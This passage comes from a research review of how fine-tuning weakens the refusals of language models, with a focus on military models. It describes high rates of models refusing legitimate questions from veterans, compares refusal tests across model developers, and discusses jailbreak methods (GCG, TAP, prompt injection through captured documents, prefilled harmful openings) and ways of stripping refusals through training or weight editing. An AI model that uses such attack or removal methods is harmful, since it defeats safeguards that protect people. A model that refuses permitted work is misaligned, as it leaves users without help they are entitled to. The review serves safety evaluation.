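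The first position is the last token of the request. The second is the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. This choice follows *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared requests that a model handled wrongly with those it handled correctly. When the model accepted a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request still resembled its state for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template it resembled its state for requests it had accepted.

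Zhao and colleagues also tested the difference by adding a question that asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, then pushing the model's hidden states in one of two directions. Pushing along the direction they had found at the request's end changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests but generally didn't change its answer to the question. So in these models, judging a request harmful and declining it are partly separate processes.

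Cao and colleagues measured how far apart a probe's scores for the two kinds of request lie, and compared that distance before and after fine-tuning:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}$$

The two μ are the average scores, and σ is the typical spread within each group. A retention of 1 means the probe separates the groups as well as before. The table lists median retention, first for the main test and then for three checks.

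| Probe | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
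| Frozen probe for the request's length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The frozen probe kept at least 97% of its separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token in all 138 models, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, the scores of harmful requests shifted toward the harmless side, while those of harmless requests did not move. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the probe with the aligned model's cutoff missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token and at most 3% at the request's last token.

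The original Llama-3.1-8B refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After one of the Alpaca runs, its answer starts "1. Plan the heist". The request's score at the template's last token fell from 1.02 to 0.52, on a scale where the aligned model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful one is 1. After training on GSM8K, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused. Across all 138 models, a larger rise in compliance went with a larger loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests at this token (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect match). In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, most of this loss came early, with median retention of the separation at 0.50 after 200 examples and 0.45 at the end.

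The checks support the result, with some qualifications. A probe for the length of the request also lost separation at the template's last token, so fine-tuning disturbs that token in general. But the harmfulness probe lost more separation than the length probe where refusals weakened, and less where they held. The refitted probe recovered part of the loss, so training had rearranged some of the information at this token rather than removing it.

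Requests from other sources are a bigger problem. The original harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes probably also learned some differences between the collections. Even before fine-tuning, the aligned model's probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of unfamiliar harmful requests. Cao and colleagues suggest using this readout as a monitor that keeps working after fine-tuning. It may well do so, but it would need a better probe or a new cutoff to catch most harmful requests.

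### Whether the models have forgotten

The fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests, but this recognition leads to refusal less often. If the models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the probes' readout at the end of the request would have weakened, and it did not. This result contradicts one version of the most familiar explanation for refusal erosion, forgetting, which Eiras and colleagues adopt for the damage from instruction data.

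A model could still recognize harm but forget to respond to it with a refusal. This narrower form of forgetting remains possible, and the drift at the template's last token is compatible with it.

Guo and colleagues argue that even the tendency to refuse remains after fine-tuning but is outweighed. They translated the hidden state at each layer into the words it would favor if the model answered from there. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more. After the training on 100 records, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%. Such fast relearning suggests that much of the old behavior remained. But a few refusal examples can also teach a model to refuse too much, and the researchers' checks after the repair covered general knowledge and reading, which would not reveal an increase in false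 refusals.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned model's last-layer state, just before the answer, with the aligned model's state, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This result doesn't show where the damage occurred. The model computes its next word directly from that state, so the swap had to restore most of the preference wherever the damage was. They found that the models with weakened and intact refusals began to differ well before the last layer, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

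Results for training on openly harmful data are similar but less consistent. Zhao and colleagues found that such training barely changed a model's internal signal of harmfulness, even as the model learned to accept harmful instructions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on ten harmful examples shifted the internal directions associated with refusal, and concludes that generic forgetting alone doesn't explain the loss of refusal. Long training may also cause real forgetting, which is how Guo and colleagues interpret the drop in general knowledge after training on 5,000 records.

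### The first few tokens of an answer

The location of the change fits the view that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer. To test this view, Qi, Panda and colleagues took harmful answers and measured at each token how much the aligned model's predictions differed from those of the pretrained model it came from:

$$D_k=\sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

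*x* is the request, *y* with the subscript <*k* is the part of the answer before token *k*, and the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. If the two models make the same prediction, *D* is zero. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, *D* was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

A second test changed how answers began. The pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1%. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Much of the visible safety therefore depends on the opening words, although the aligned model still avoided harmful content after most harmful openings.

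Harmless data can disturb those opening words by accident. Safety-trained chat models tend to begin ordinary answers with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while training records often start with the answer itself. If the model gives a record's first token a probability of 0.001 and a later token a probability of 0.5, the first adds 6.9 to the loss and the second only 0.7. Early training therefore changes the start of answers most. The model computes its refusals at the same position, so the change can affect them too.

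The timing supports this account. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on the conversation summaries, its rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which cut the final rate of harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8% with no loss in the quality of the summaries. Large early updates therefore caused most of the damage in that run. But raising the learning rate gradually is not enough in general. Cao and colleagues also did so, over about six steps, and instruction-style data still weakened refusals in most of their runs.

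The finding that safety training acts mostly on the first words of an answer fits well with the finding that the internal change occurs at the token where the model computes the first word. In a related experiment on aligned models, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template's tokens for the start of an answer into the middle of a harmful one. The hidden states at the inserted tokens signaled harm far more clearly than those at the words the model had just written, so information about the harm was available throughout the answer, but the model was not using it to stop.

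These results don't prove that the drift causes the lost refusals, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does. A probe shows what information a hidden state carries, but the model may not use that information. The results would look much the same if the drift were only a by-product of the model learning to answer directly.

The study's findings on behavior also exclude models that reason before they answer, such as gpt-oss, the starting point for EdgeRunner 20B. The researchers tried one such model, a version of Llama trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It almost stopped reasoning after training on instruction-style data, so they could not fairly compare its answers before and after.

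All five datasets were civilian, and so were the harmless test requests, which came from Dolly and Alpaca. Legitimate military questions probably more closely resemble a third group in the study, harmless requests written to look harmful. In the aligned models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of these as harmful, while the probe at the request's last token flagged 1% to 6%. If training on doctrine lowered the scores at the template's last token, the model might be losing protection against harmful requests, wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones, or both. Telling these apart would require separate sets of unlawful and legitimate military requests.

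## Fine-tuning experiments with medical, legal, financial and cybersecurity data

Medicine, law, finance and cybersecurity are the closest civilian counterparts to defense in the fine-tuning research. Professionals in these fields ask legitimate questions that a chat model may decline, such as which dose of a drug is fatal or how a piece of malware spreads. Cybersecurity is nearest to defense in subject because its training data describe attacks. Legal and financial texts are less violent but resemble military doctrine in form, because many are rules and reports. Medicine is the furthest from combat, but it allows the most direct comparison, because two research teams trained the same chat model on the same medical dataset and got very different results.

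### Cybersecurity data that include attacks

ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, assembled 54,928 instruction-response pairs and fine-tuned seven open-weight models on them. Malware accounts for 35% of the pairs, and phishing and other social engineering for 25%. Some of the material comes from official standards, incident reports and hacking competitions. The researchers also included phishing campaigns, malware code and known exploits, partly to strain the models' safeguards.

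The researchers ran 275 attacks on each model before and after fine-tuning, based on a list of ten risks from the security organization OWASP. The attacks targeted 25 weaknesses in 11 ways each, for example by encoding a request or spreading it over several turns of conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks, and GPT-4o scored the results from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Every model became less secure in every category. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in resistance to prompt injection (input written to make a model abandon its instructions), from 0.95 to 0.15.

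That figure measures how well the model resists attacks, not how often it refuses, so a model could score 0.15 and still decline most harmful requests made openly. In the category closest to refusals, which covered illegal activity, toxicity, bias, graphic content and personal safety, the same model fell from 0.93 to 0.20. But the test disguised these requests too, so the score doesn't show how the model would answer undisguised ones.

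The training data contain malicious material, so the experiment doesn't test benign fine-tuning either. ElZemity and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the damage comes from the malicious records and how much from a weakness in the models. Separating the two would require another set of models trained only on the harmless records. The training was also very heavy. Ten passes through the data in batches of eight come to about 68,700 steps, at the learning rate that Cao and colleagues used for 200 steps.

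It is also unclear which versions of the starting models the researchers used. The paper's references link to the pretrained versions of six of the seven, which have had no refusal training. If the researchers used those versions, the high starting scores need another explanation.

The result is still relevant to defense, because a military cyber unit might well train a model on real exploits. A unit that checked only the model's skills could easily miss the damage, since Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 10,000 cybersecurity questions rose from 71.25% to 88.50% after fine-tuning.

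A second security model showed the opposite result. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports a pass rate of 95.00% on a safety test for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, compared with 62.75% for the general chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The security model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. However, it ran with its own system prompt, and the report mentions none for Llama, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt. A reasoning version of the security model scored 93.00% with an adapted prompt. Instructions in the prompt may therefore account for much of the good result, and a user who can edit the prompt can remove them.

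### Conflicting results for medical exam questions

*RefusalGuard* reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests, depending on the test, after training on MedQA's medical exam questions. This training used ordinary LoRA without protection, as a baseline for the paper's own protective method. Cao and colleagues also used LoRA to train the same chat model on the same dataset, but found that it complied with 1.0% to 1.4% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% before training.

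| | Cao and colleagues | *RefusalGuard*, ordinary LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights trained | LoRA of rank 16, attention layers only | LoRA, details not reported |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | Not reported |
| Length of training | 200 steps, 1,600 examples | Not reported |
| Form of the target answers | Not reported | Not reported |
| Test requests | 288 from AdvBench and HarmBench | AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench |
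| Scoring | Deflections count as safe | Refusals and successful attacks add up to 100% |
| Harmful answers before training | 0.7% | Not reported for this run |
| Harmful answers after training | 1.0% to 1.4% | 33% to 38% |

The choice of test requests can't explain much of the gap. Cao and colleagues split 720 requests between fitting their probes and testing the models. Of these, 520 came from AdvBench, and *RefusalGuard* reports a 35% success rate for harmful requests on AdvBench alone. Scoring could explain some of the gap, because refusals and successes add up to 100% in the second study, so an answer that deflected had to count as one or the other. If it counted as a success, a model that lectured the user or gave only warnings would look more harmful than it did in the first study.

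The length and strength of training are a more likely cause. *RefusalGuard* tracks Llama-3.1-8B through another run but doesn't name the data. The success rate of harmful requests was 7% at the start, 17% after 200 steps and 41% after 1,000. If the MedQA run lasted about as long, most of the damage could have happened after the point where Cao and colleagues stopped. But the final figures for the *RefusalGuard* run match those of a method that edits the model's hidden states instead of using LoRA, so the run is only a rough guide. The earlier math results also fit this explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found far more damage from GSM8K when they trained more layers on more examples.

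The form of the answers could also matter. A team can train a model to answer a MedQA question with a single letter, the text of the correct option or a full explanation. Explanations would make the records more like instruction-style data. Neither paper reports which form the training data used.

Medical content is an unlikely cause, because *RefusalGuard* found almost the same damage from every harmless dataset it tried on this model. Refusal rates were 62% to 67% after MedQA, 61% to 66% after GSM8K and 60.5% to 65.5% after OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions. However, Cao and colleagues found a large difference between instruction-style and task-style data in the same model. The conflict over MedQA is therefore part of a wider disagreement between the two studies about whether the type of harmless data matters.

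The *RefusalGuard* scores are also difficult to reconcile. After training on MedQA, 42% of the answers to AdvBench received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, but only 35% counted as successful attacks. With the paper's protective method, the figures were 24% and 4%. Some answers that counted as refusals must therefore have been rated very harmful, so it is unclear what either score measures.

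For short, light training, the result from Cao and colleagues deserves more trust because they published the recipe and the baseline rate, and repeated the run with three seeds. It is weak evidence about a project that trains on hundreds of thousands of records. A useful next experiment would continue their MedQA run for several thousand steps and score the saved models by both methods.

### Medical models that other teams released

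Evidence from finished medical models also conflicts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares several of them with the models they came from on high-risk medical questions. Unsafe answers were 59.6 percentage points more common in UltraMedical but 35.8 points less common in Aloe-Beta, though both are medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes Aloe-Beta's decrease to safety examples in its training data.

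These two comparisons used different baseline models. Aloe-Beta was compared with the pretrained Llama, which had no refusal training and gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time. Its improvement shows that medical training with safety examples can make a model safer, but not that such training preserves refusals a model already has. UltraMedical's starting rate of unsafe answers can't have been above 40.4%, since no rate can exceed 100%, so it was compared with a safer model, probably the chat version.

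*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found nearly the opposite when it tested models as controllers for a care robot. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Aloe, Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were less safe. Medical fine-tuning had no significant safety benefit overall. A label such as "medical model" evidently predicts very little about safety. A defense buyer should expect the same of "military model", because the label doesn't specify the starting model, the training recipe or whether the training data included safety examples.

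### Medical, legal and financial models under attack

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, mainly study a repair method, but they also tested five public models before any repair. Other teams had fine-tuned these models from Llama-2-7b-Chat or Gemma-2-9b-it. The legal and financial versions of Llama are particularly relevant to military doctrine because they came from earlier work on adapting models through reading comprehension, and people who train military models also turn documents into questions and answers.

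The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before repair. The plain requests are the first 100 in AdvBench. The requests from the model's own field come from a medical safety benchmark and two new sets, one of 201 legal requests and one of 142 financial requests. The last four columns show results for attacks. Altered decoding changes how the model selects each word. GCG uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. GPTFuzz generates variations on known jailbreak prompts, and TAP uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

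| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | Own field | Altered decoding | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, medical | 0 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 31 | 8.8 | 22 |
| Llama-2, legal | 0 | 17.0 | 29.6 | 66 | 15.0 | 58 |
| Llama-2, financial | 0 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 62 | 7.8 | 28 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 1 | 20.0 | 9.4 | 36 | 68.6 | 36 |
| Gemma-2, financial | 21 | 71.8 | 49.2 | 66 | 64.7 | 8 |

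The medical, legal and financial versions of Llama each refused all 100 plain requests from AdvBench, though a true failure rate of up to about 3% could still produce no failures in a sample of that size. Under the GCG attack, between 31% and 66% of harmful requests succeeded, a weakness that a test with only plain general requests would have missed in all three models.

The models also gave harmful answers without attacks. The medical Llama failed on 28.8% of the harmful medical requests, so a model that refuses to help with a bomb can still give dangerous or unethical medical advice. The gap between general and domain-specific requests was even larger for the financial Gemma, which failed on 21% of the plain general requests and 71.8% of the financial ones.

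It is unclear how much of this came from fine-tuning, because Chhabra and colleagues did not report scores for the original chat models on the same tests. An older benchmark, *HarmBench* (2024), allows a rough comparison for Llama. It reports that harmful requests to the original Llama-2-7b-Chat succeeded 0.6% of the time when made directly, 31.9% under GCG and 9.1% under TAP. The medical version's 31% under GCG is therefore no sign of damage, while the legal and financial versions look about twice as vulnerable as the original. The requests and the details of the attacks differed, so even a twofold difference is only suggestive. There are no comparison scores for the requests from each model's own field, and the original models may have answered many of those too.

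With altered decoding, 18.4% of the harmful requests to the medical Llama succeeded when the researchers left out the chat template, compared with 1.4% when they kept it. The table gives the rates without the template for the Llama models, so its altered-decoding column overstates the risk from an ordinary chat interface. A military team that runs a model with different template markers from those used in the model's safety training should test refusals with the markers it will use.

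Measurements inside the medical Llama suggest that fine-tuning had weakened its refusals somewhat, even though it still refused every plain harmful request. Chhabra and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests through the original chat model and the medical version. The medical version's hidden states at the last token before the answer separated the two kinds of request less clearly than the original's. The 13th layer's contribution to refusal was also about a quarter weaker, almost entirely because earlier layers had changed.

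This resembles the drift that Cao and colleagues found at the same point in the input, but here plain requests were still refused. One possible explanation is that refusal has a safety margin. Fine-tuning may use up part of it without changing any answer to a plain request, leaving less for an attack to overcome. The study doesn't test this directly, and in the older benchmark the medical model was no easier to break with GCG than the original.

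### What carries over to defense data

The form of the answers is probably a better guide than the subject to how these results carry over to defense data. A question about who approves a convoy's route could have the letter "B" as its target answer or a paragraph explaining the chain of approval. Very short answers like the letter damaged refusals in the experiments by Guan and colleagues, while the paragraph resembles the instruction-style data that weakened refusals in most of the runs by Cao and colleagues. Neither form is safe by default, and a good result with one is weak evidence about the other. EdgeRunner's doctrine records pair questions with written answers, so OpenOrca and CyberLLMInstruct are closer comparisons than a multiple-choice exam.

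The effect of violent content is less clear. Of the five public models, the one with the weakest refusals was trained on financial data, so a model can have poor refusals without training on attacks. Whether descriptions of attacks make the damage worse is unknown, because the one experiment that used them had no harmless comparison set. For defense data, the type of request may matter more than how violent the text is. A request to summarize an ambush report trains the model to summarize, but a request for a way to plan an ambush is more like the malicious part of CyberLLMInstruct, even if the planning is lawful, because the starting model may refuse it. A team can estimate the size of this problem before training by sending its prompts to the starting model and counting the refusals.

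The right test requests depend on how a military will use the model. Plain requests are the best guide to what happens when an authorized soldier asks for something unlawful. They need to include military requests, such as asking for a plan to move weapons in marked ambulances, because testing with general requests alone would not have revealed the medical Llama's failures on medical requests.

Attacks matter more for a model that reads enemy documents or runs on equipment that an enemy could capture. A captured report can contain hidden instructions, so resistance to prompt injection is important for intelligence work, even though it isn't a measure of refusal. GCG needs access to the model's weights, which a thief could get from a stolen laptop with an open-weight model on it. The thief could also remove the refusals by further training, so resistance to GCG would offer only limited protection.

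## Refusal tests on models fine-tuned for military use

Developers of military models have published far more about the models' knowledge than about their refusals. The only published comparison of refusals before and after military training seems to be between gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B, which EdgeRunner AI built from gpt-oss-20b. In March 2026 FitzGerald and colleagues tested both on MIL-DEFLECT, a benchmark of three sets of military questions. Training on 1.6 million military records had left the refusal rate almost unchanged, whereas instruction-style data weakened refusals in most of the civilian experiments.

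### The questions and the scoring

US Army veterans wrote the first set of 221 questions without help from AI. The main author had served 20 years in the special forces. Each question had to be realistic, common among soldiers, and likely to make a chat model refuse. Because the questions were meant to trigger refusals, the refusal rates don't estimate how often a model would refuse a soldier in a normal week.

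The other two sets are synthetic. For one, gpt-oss-120b wrote 1,047 questions in 62 categories, such as drone swarm coordination. FitzGerald and colleagues describe these as legitimate queries, but they prompted the model to write requests that an aligned assistant "should *refuse* to answer", such as requests for classified details. A later filter removed requests for illegal activities. Some of the questions have no answer; for example, one is about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment but doesn't name a carrier.

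For the last set, three other language models wrote and graded variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers kept the 1,500 highest-rated. Every tested model refused fewer of the variations than of the originals, perhaps because the grading rewarded realism and variety but not the likelihood of a refusal. But models that refused more of the originals also refused more of the variations, with a correlation above 0.9. The 1,047-question set is a weaker substitute for the veterans' questions, with correlations of 0.6 and above. For example, Cohere's Command R+ answered 17.5% of the veterans' questions and 56.7% of that set.

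To score each response, software first searches it for words that often appear in refusals. The list includes "I can't" and "unfortunately", but also "safe", "legal" and "never". A response with none of them counts as an answer. Otherwise, a second language model judges whether the tested model refused for reasons of safety or policy, deflected, or lacked the information. Blank responses form a separate category.

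The researchers also tried using only the second model as a judge, but it marked many full answers as refusals. They think the violent content triggered the judge's own safety training. The word search avoids much of this problem, but it counts an evasive reply as an answer if the reply contains none of the listed words. Three different judge models gave the same label in 98.6% to 99.4% of cases. The judges could still make the same mistakes, and the researchers have not yet checked the labels against human labels.

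### Results for 34 models

The test covered 31 general models and three military ones. The table gives some of the results on the veterans' questions, in percent. Where a row adds up to less than 100, most of the remaining responses are ones in which the model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
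| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3 | 42.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
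| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Refusal rates vary widely by developer. All six OpenAI models refused at least 87% of the veterans' questions, and Amazon's four Nova models refused about 90% or more. A military customer who fine-tunes DeepSeek R1 instead of gpt-oss-20b starts with a refusal rate 71 percentage points lower. The newest models in the test date from December 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models would refuse.

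Deflections need their own column, separate from flat refusals. MiniMax M2 answered only 8.7% of the questions, but it would seem much more willing to help than Amazon's models if only flat refusals were counted.

Earlier tests of EdgeRunner 20B's ability had not shown that it would decline nearly every question the veterans wrote. In October 2025, FitzGerald and colleagues reported that it matched or beat GPT-5 on most of their military tests, which covered subjects such as infantry tactics, combat medicine and cyber operations. A typical question asked how artillery units provide counterfire when the enemy is jamming their communications.

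### gpt-oss-20b before and after military training

gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions and EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7%. The published percentages fit three responses to each question, or 663 per model. If so, gpt-oss-20b refused 643 times and answered 20 times, while EdgeRunner 20B refused 641 times, answered 20 times and deflected twice. The whole difference is two responses.

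How large a real fall could chance have hidden? For two independent samples of *n* questions, with refusal rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With *n* = 221 and rates of 0.970 and 0.967, this gives 0.0166, or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 3.0 points to a fall of 3.6. A fall of more than about 4 points is unlikely. The same calculation for the other sets gives:

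| Question set | gpt-oss-20b refused | EdgeRunner 20B refused | Fall, in points | Standard error | 95% range for the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans' questions (221) | 97.0% | 96.7% | 0.3 | 1.7 | −3.0 to 3.6 |
| Questions by gpt-oss-120b (1,047) | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
| Variations on the veterans' questions (1,500) | 78.5% | 77.4% | 1.1 | 1.5 | −1.9 to 4.1 |

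These ranges are probably too wide. Both models received the same questions, which removes some of the chance variation that the formula assumes. The calculation also treats the three responses to each question as one, although repeated responses add a little information. However, the formula is only approximate for rates this close to 100%.

Either way, the result rules out an effect of the usual size. Even a change of 10 points, the threshold Cao and colleagues used, would have been obvious on military questions.

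The set of 1,500 questions is more informative than the veterans' set, even though its questions are less authentic. When a model refuses 97% of questions, most of its refusals may be so firm that a moderate weakening changes few of them. If training had cut the odds of a refusal by 40%, the refusal rate on the veterans' questions would have fallen only from 97.0% to 95.1%, which the test could easily have missed. The rate on the 1,500 questions would have fallen from 78.5% to about 69%, which the test would have detected, but it actually fell by 1.1 points.

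Another experiment in the same paper also suggests that a model can change somewhat before it starts refusing fewer questions. The team made several versions of EdgeRunner 20B by editing its weights to suppress refusals to different degrees. It measured each edit's effect by KL divergence, which compares two models' predictions and is zero when they match. Versions with a divergence of up to 0.16 still answered only 3% to 6% of the veterans' questions, but a version at 0.21 answered 29.6% and one at 0.43 answered 69.5%. MIL-DEFLECT can therefore detect a large loss of refusals, but it may miss smaller changes that precede one. Military training could have moved EdgeRunner 20B closer to such a loss without visibly affecting its score.

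### How far to trust the comparison

The team tested gpt-oss-20b through Amazon's Bedrock service and EdgeRunner 20B on vLLM, a program for running models on one's own machines. Hosting can change the instructions around a question, the amount of reasoning or the filters applied to the output, any of which could affect refusals. Such differences could have produced the observed match by cancelling out the effect of training on all three question sets, but this is not very likely.

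The paper contains two sets of scores for Gemma 3 12B, which give a rough idea of how much results vary when the same model is tested twice. Its answer rates differ by 0.1, 1.4 and 0.8 points on the three question sets. Those of gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B differ by 0.0, 0.0 and 1.4 points, so fine-tuning on military records changed the answer rates about as much as retesting did.

EdgeRunner AI tested its own product, which is normally a reason for caution. The company wanted fewer refusals, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its model refused soldiers' requests. However, the result also supports its case for removing refusals deliberately. Independent researchers can check only part of the work, because the company has released only the 1,047-question set, the least realistic of the three.

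A bigger limitation is that the veterans' questions are all legitimate, so the test measures only false refusals. Concern about refusal erosion is mainly about harmful requests, and the team did not test gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B on the same civilian harmful requests. Both kinds of refusal probably depend on many of the same mechanisms. If anything, training would probably weaken refusals of borderline military questions before refusals of openly harmful requests. The stable scores are therefore some evidence, though only indirect, that refusals of harmful requests survived too.

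The weight-editing experiment supplies half of the missing comparison. It measured how often each edited version of EdgeRunner 20B still refused a separate set of non-military requests. The version with the weakest edit refused 95% of them, and its KL divergence from EdgeRunner 20B rounds to zero, so the unedited model probably refuses about as often. This means gpt-oss-20b could refuse at most about 5 percentage points more, apart from sampling error. The requests are apparently a standard collection of harmful prompts, so EdgeRunner 20B seems to have kept most of its ordinary civilian refusals as well.

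These tests did not include attacks, so EdgeRunner 20B could have the same weakness as the version of Llama-2 fine-tuned for legal use, which refused plain harmful requests but often complied under an automated attack.

### Why the refusals may have survived

The October 2025 paper describes more than 40 training runs on gpt-oss-20b, but the team did not measure refusals in any of them, so any explanation is a hypothesis. The team trained the released model for ten passes through the data, with a learning rate of one millionth, batches of 1,536, and the Alpaca chat template, which is distinct from the Alpaca dataset.

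Gentle training is the most obvious candidate, and it was probably gentler than the earlier estimate of 8,000 to 16,000 steps suggests. That estimate assumes that each place in a batch held one record. But FitzGerald and colleagues packed records into sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a batch held up to 6.3 million tokens. If the average record has 200 tokens, which is a guess, training took about 500 steps. A weight would then have moved by at most roughly 0.0005, about a fifteenth of the limit for Qi and colleagues' run on the Alpaca dataset.

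The team chose these settings to protect the model's abilities. In three otherwise identical runs with smaller batches, it used learning rates of one, five and ten millionths. Errors on the infantry test were 35%, 163% and 515% higher, respectively, than the released model's. Even the highest of these learning rates is half the one that Qi and colleagues used. A team that tunes gpt-oss-20b carefully enough to keep its skills may therefore protect its refusals without trying to. Running MIL-DEFLECT on those three models would be an easy way to test this idea.

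The refusals may also have stayed stable because training didn't change the model much. The published military results compare EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 but not with its base model, gpt-oss-20b, so they don't show how much it learned from the 1.6 million records. If it learned little, the stable refusals are less surprising and less reassuring, because heavier training might remove them.

The filtered data could also have helped preserve the model's refusals. gpt-oss-20b might have declined few of the filtered questions about doctrine and procedures, in which case training rarely rewarded it for answering something it used to refuse. But Alpaca and Dolly also contain few such questions, and they weakened refusals in most models. The team built its general military test with a modified version of the same pipeline, and a sample answer from that test is a numbered list. If many training answers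 looked like that, they resembled the list-style records that did unusual damage to Llama-2's refusals. The filtered data are therefore a weaker explanation than the training settings.

The chat template is more promising. The team trained the released model with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant but ran it with harmony. In Cao and colleagues' models, the harmfulness signal weakened mostly at the template's last token, so a model that learns to answer directly after one set of markers may change less when it is run with a different set. The team found that this mismatch preserved the model's reasoning better. However, the comparison model trained with harmony also had a smaller batch and fewer passes, so the template may not account for all of that benefit.

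gpt-oss-20b also learned to refuse in an unusual way, by reasoning about a written policy before answering. The 1.6 million records contained no reasoning, and the team rejected settings that disturbed it. If the model decides to refuse while it reasons, training that leaves the reasoning alone could leave refusals alone too. The scores for Grok 4.1 Fast show that reasoning can make a large difference, since its refusal rate was 41.6% with reasoning off and 83.3% with it on. Testing EdgeRunner 20B with its reasoning cut short would show whether its refusals depend on it.

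More than one of these explanations may be correct. A team that copies only the low learning rate, or trains a non-reasoning model, may not get the same result.

### EdgeRunner Medium and its missing baseline

EdgeRunner Medium, which the company made by fine-tuning the 24-billion-weight Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions, more than any of the general models except DeepSeek R1. This score is not evidence that military training reduced the model's refusals, because FitzGerald and colleagues do not report a score for the untuned Mistral Small 3.2, and none seems to have been published elsewhere.

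If the untuned Mistral Small 3.2 answers 20% of the questions, fine-tuning removed more than half of its refusals. If it answers 65%, fine-tuning did almost nothing, and if it answers 75%, fine-tuning made the model more cautious. General models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of the questions, so their scores give little indication of the untuned model's rate. Another Mistral model, Ministral-8B, complied with a high share of harmful requests before fine-tuning, which makes a high starting rate plausible for Mistral Small 3.2, but the models and requests differed.

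Anyone could fill part of this gap by testing Mistral Small 3.2 on the 1,047-question set, since the model's weights and the questions are both public. EdgeRunner Medium answered 67.5% of the questions.

### Military models without a refusal test

For the US Army's TRACLM, Ruiz and Sell collected more than 4,300 unclassified documents from the Army's publishing office, containing about 82 million usable tokens. Army regulations make up 20% of the text, technique publications 19% and technical manuals 15%. The first version was trained on the raw text, the second on the text and then the Alpaca dataset, and the third on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the documents. All three versions started from pretrained models that had no trained refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

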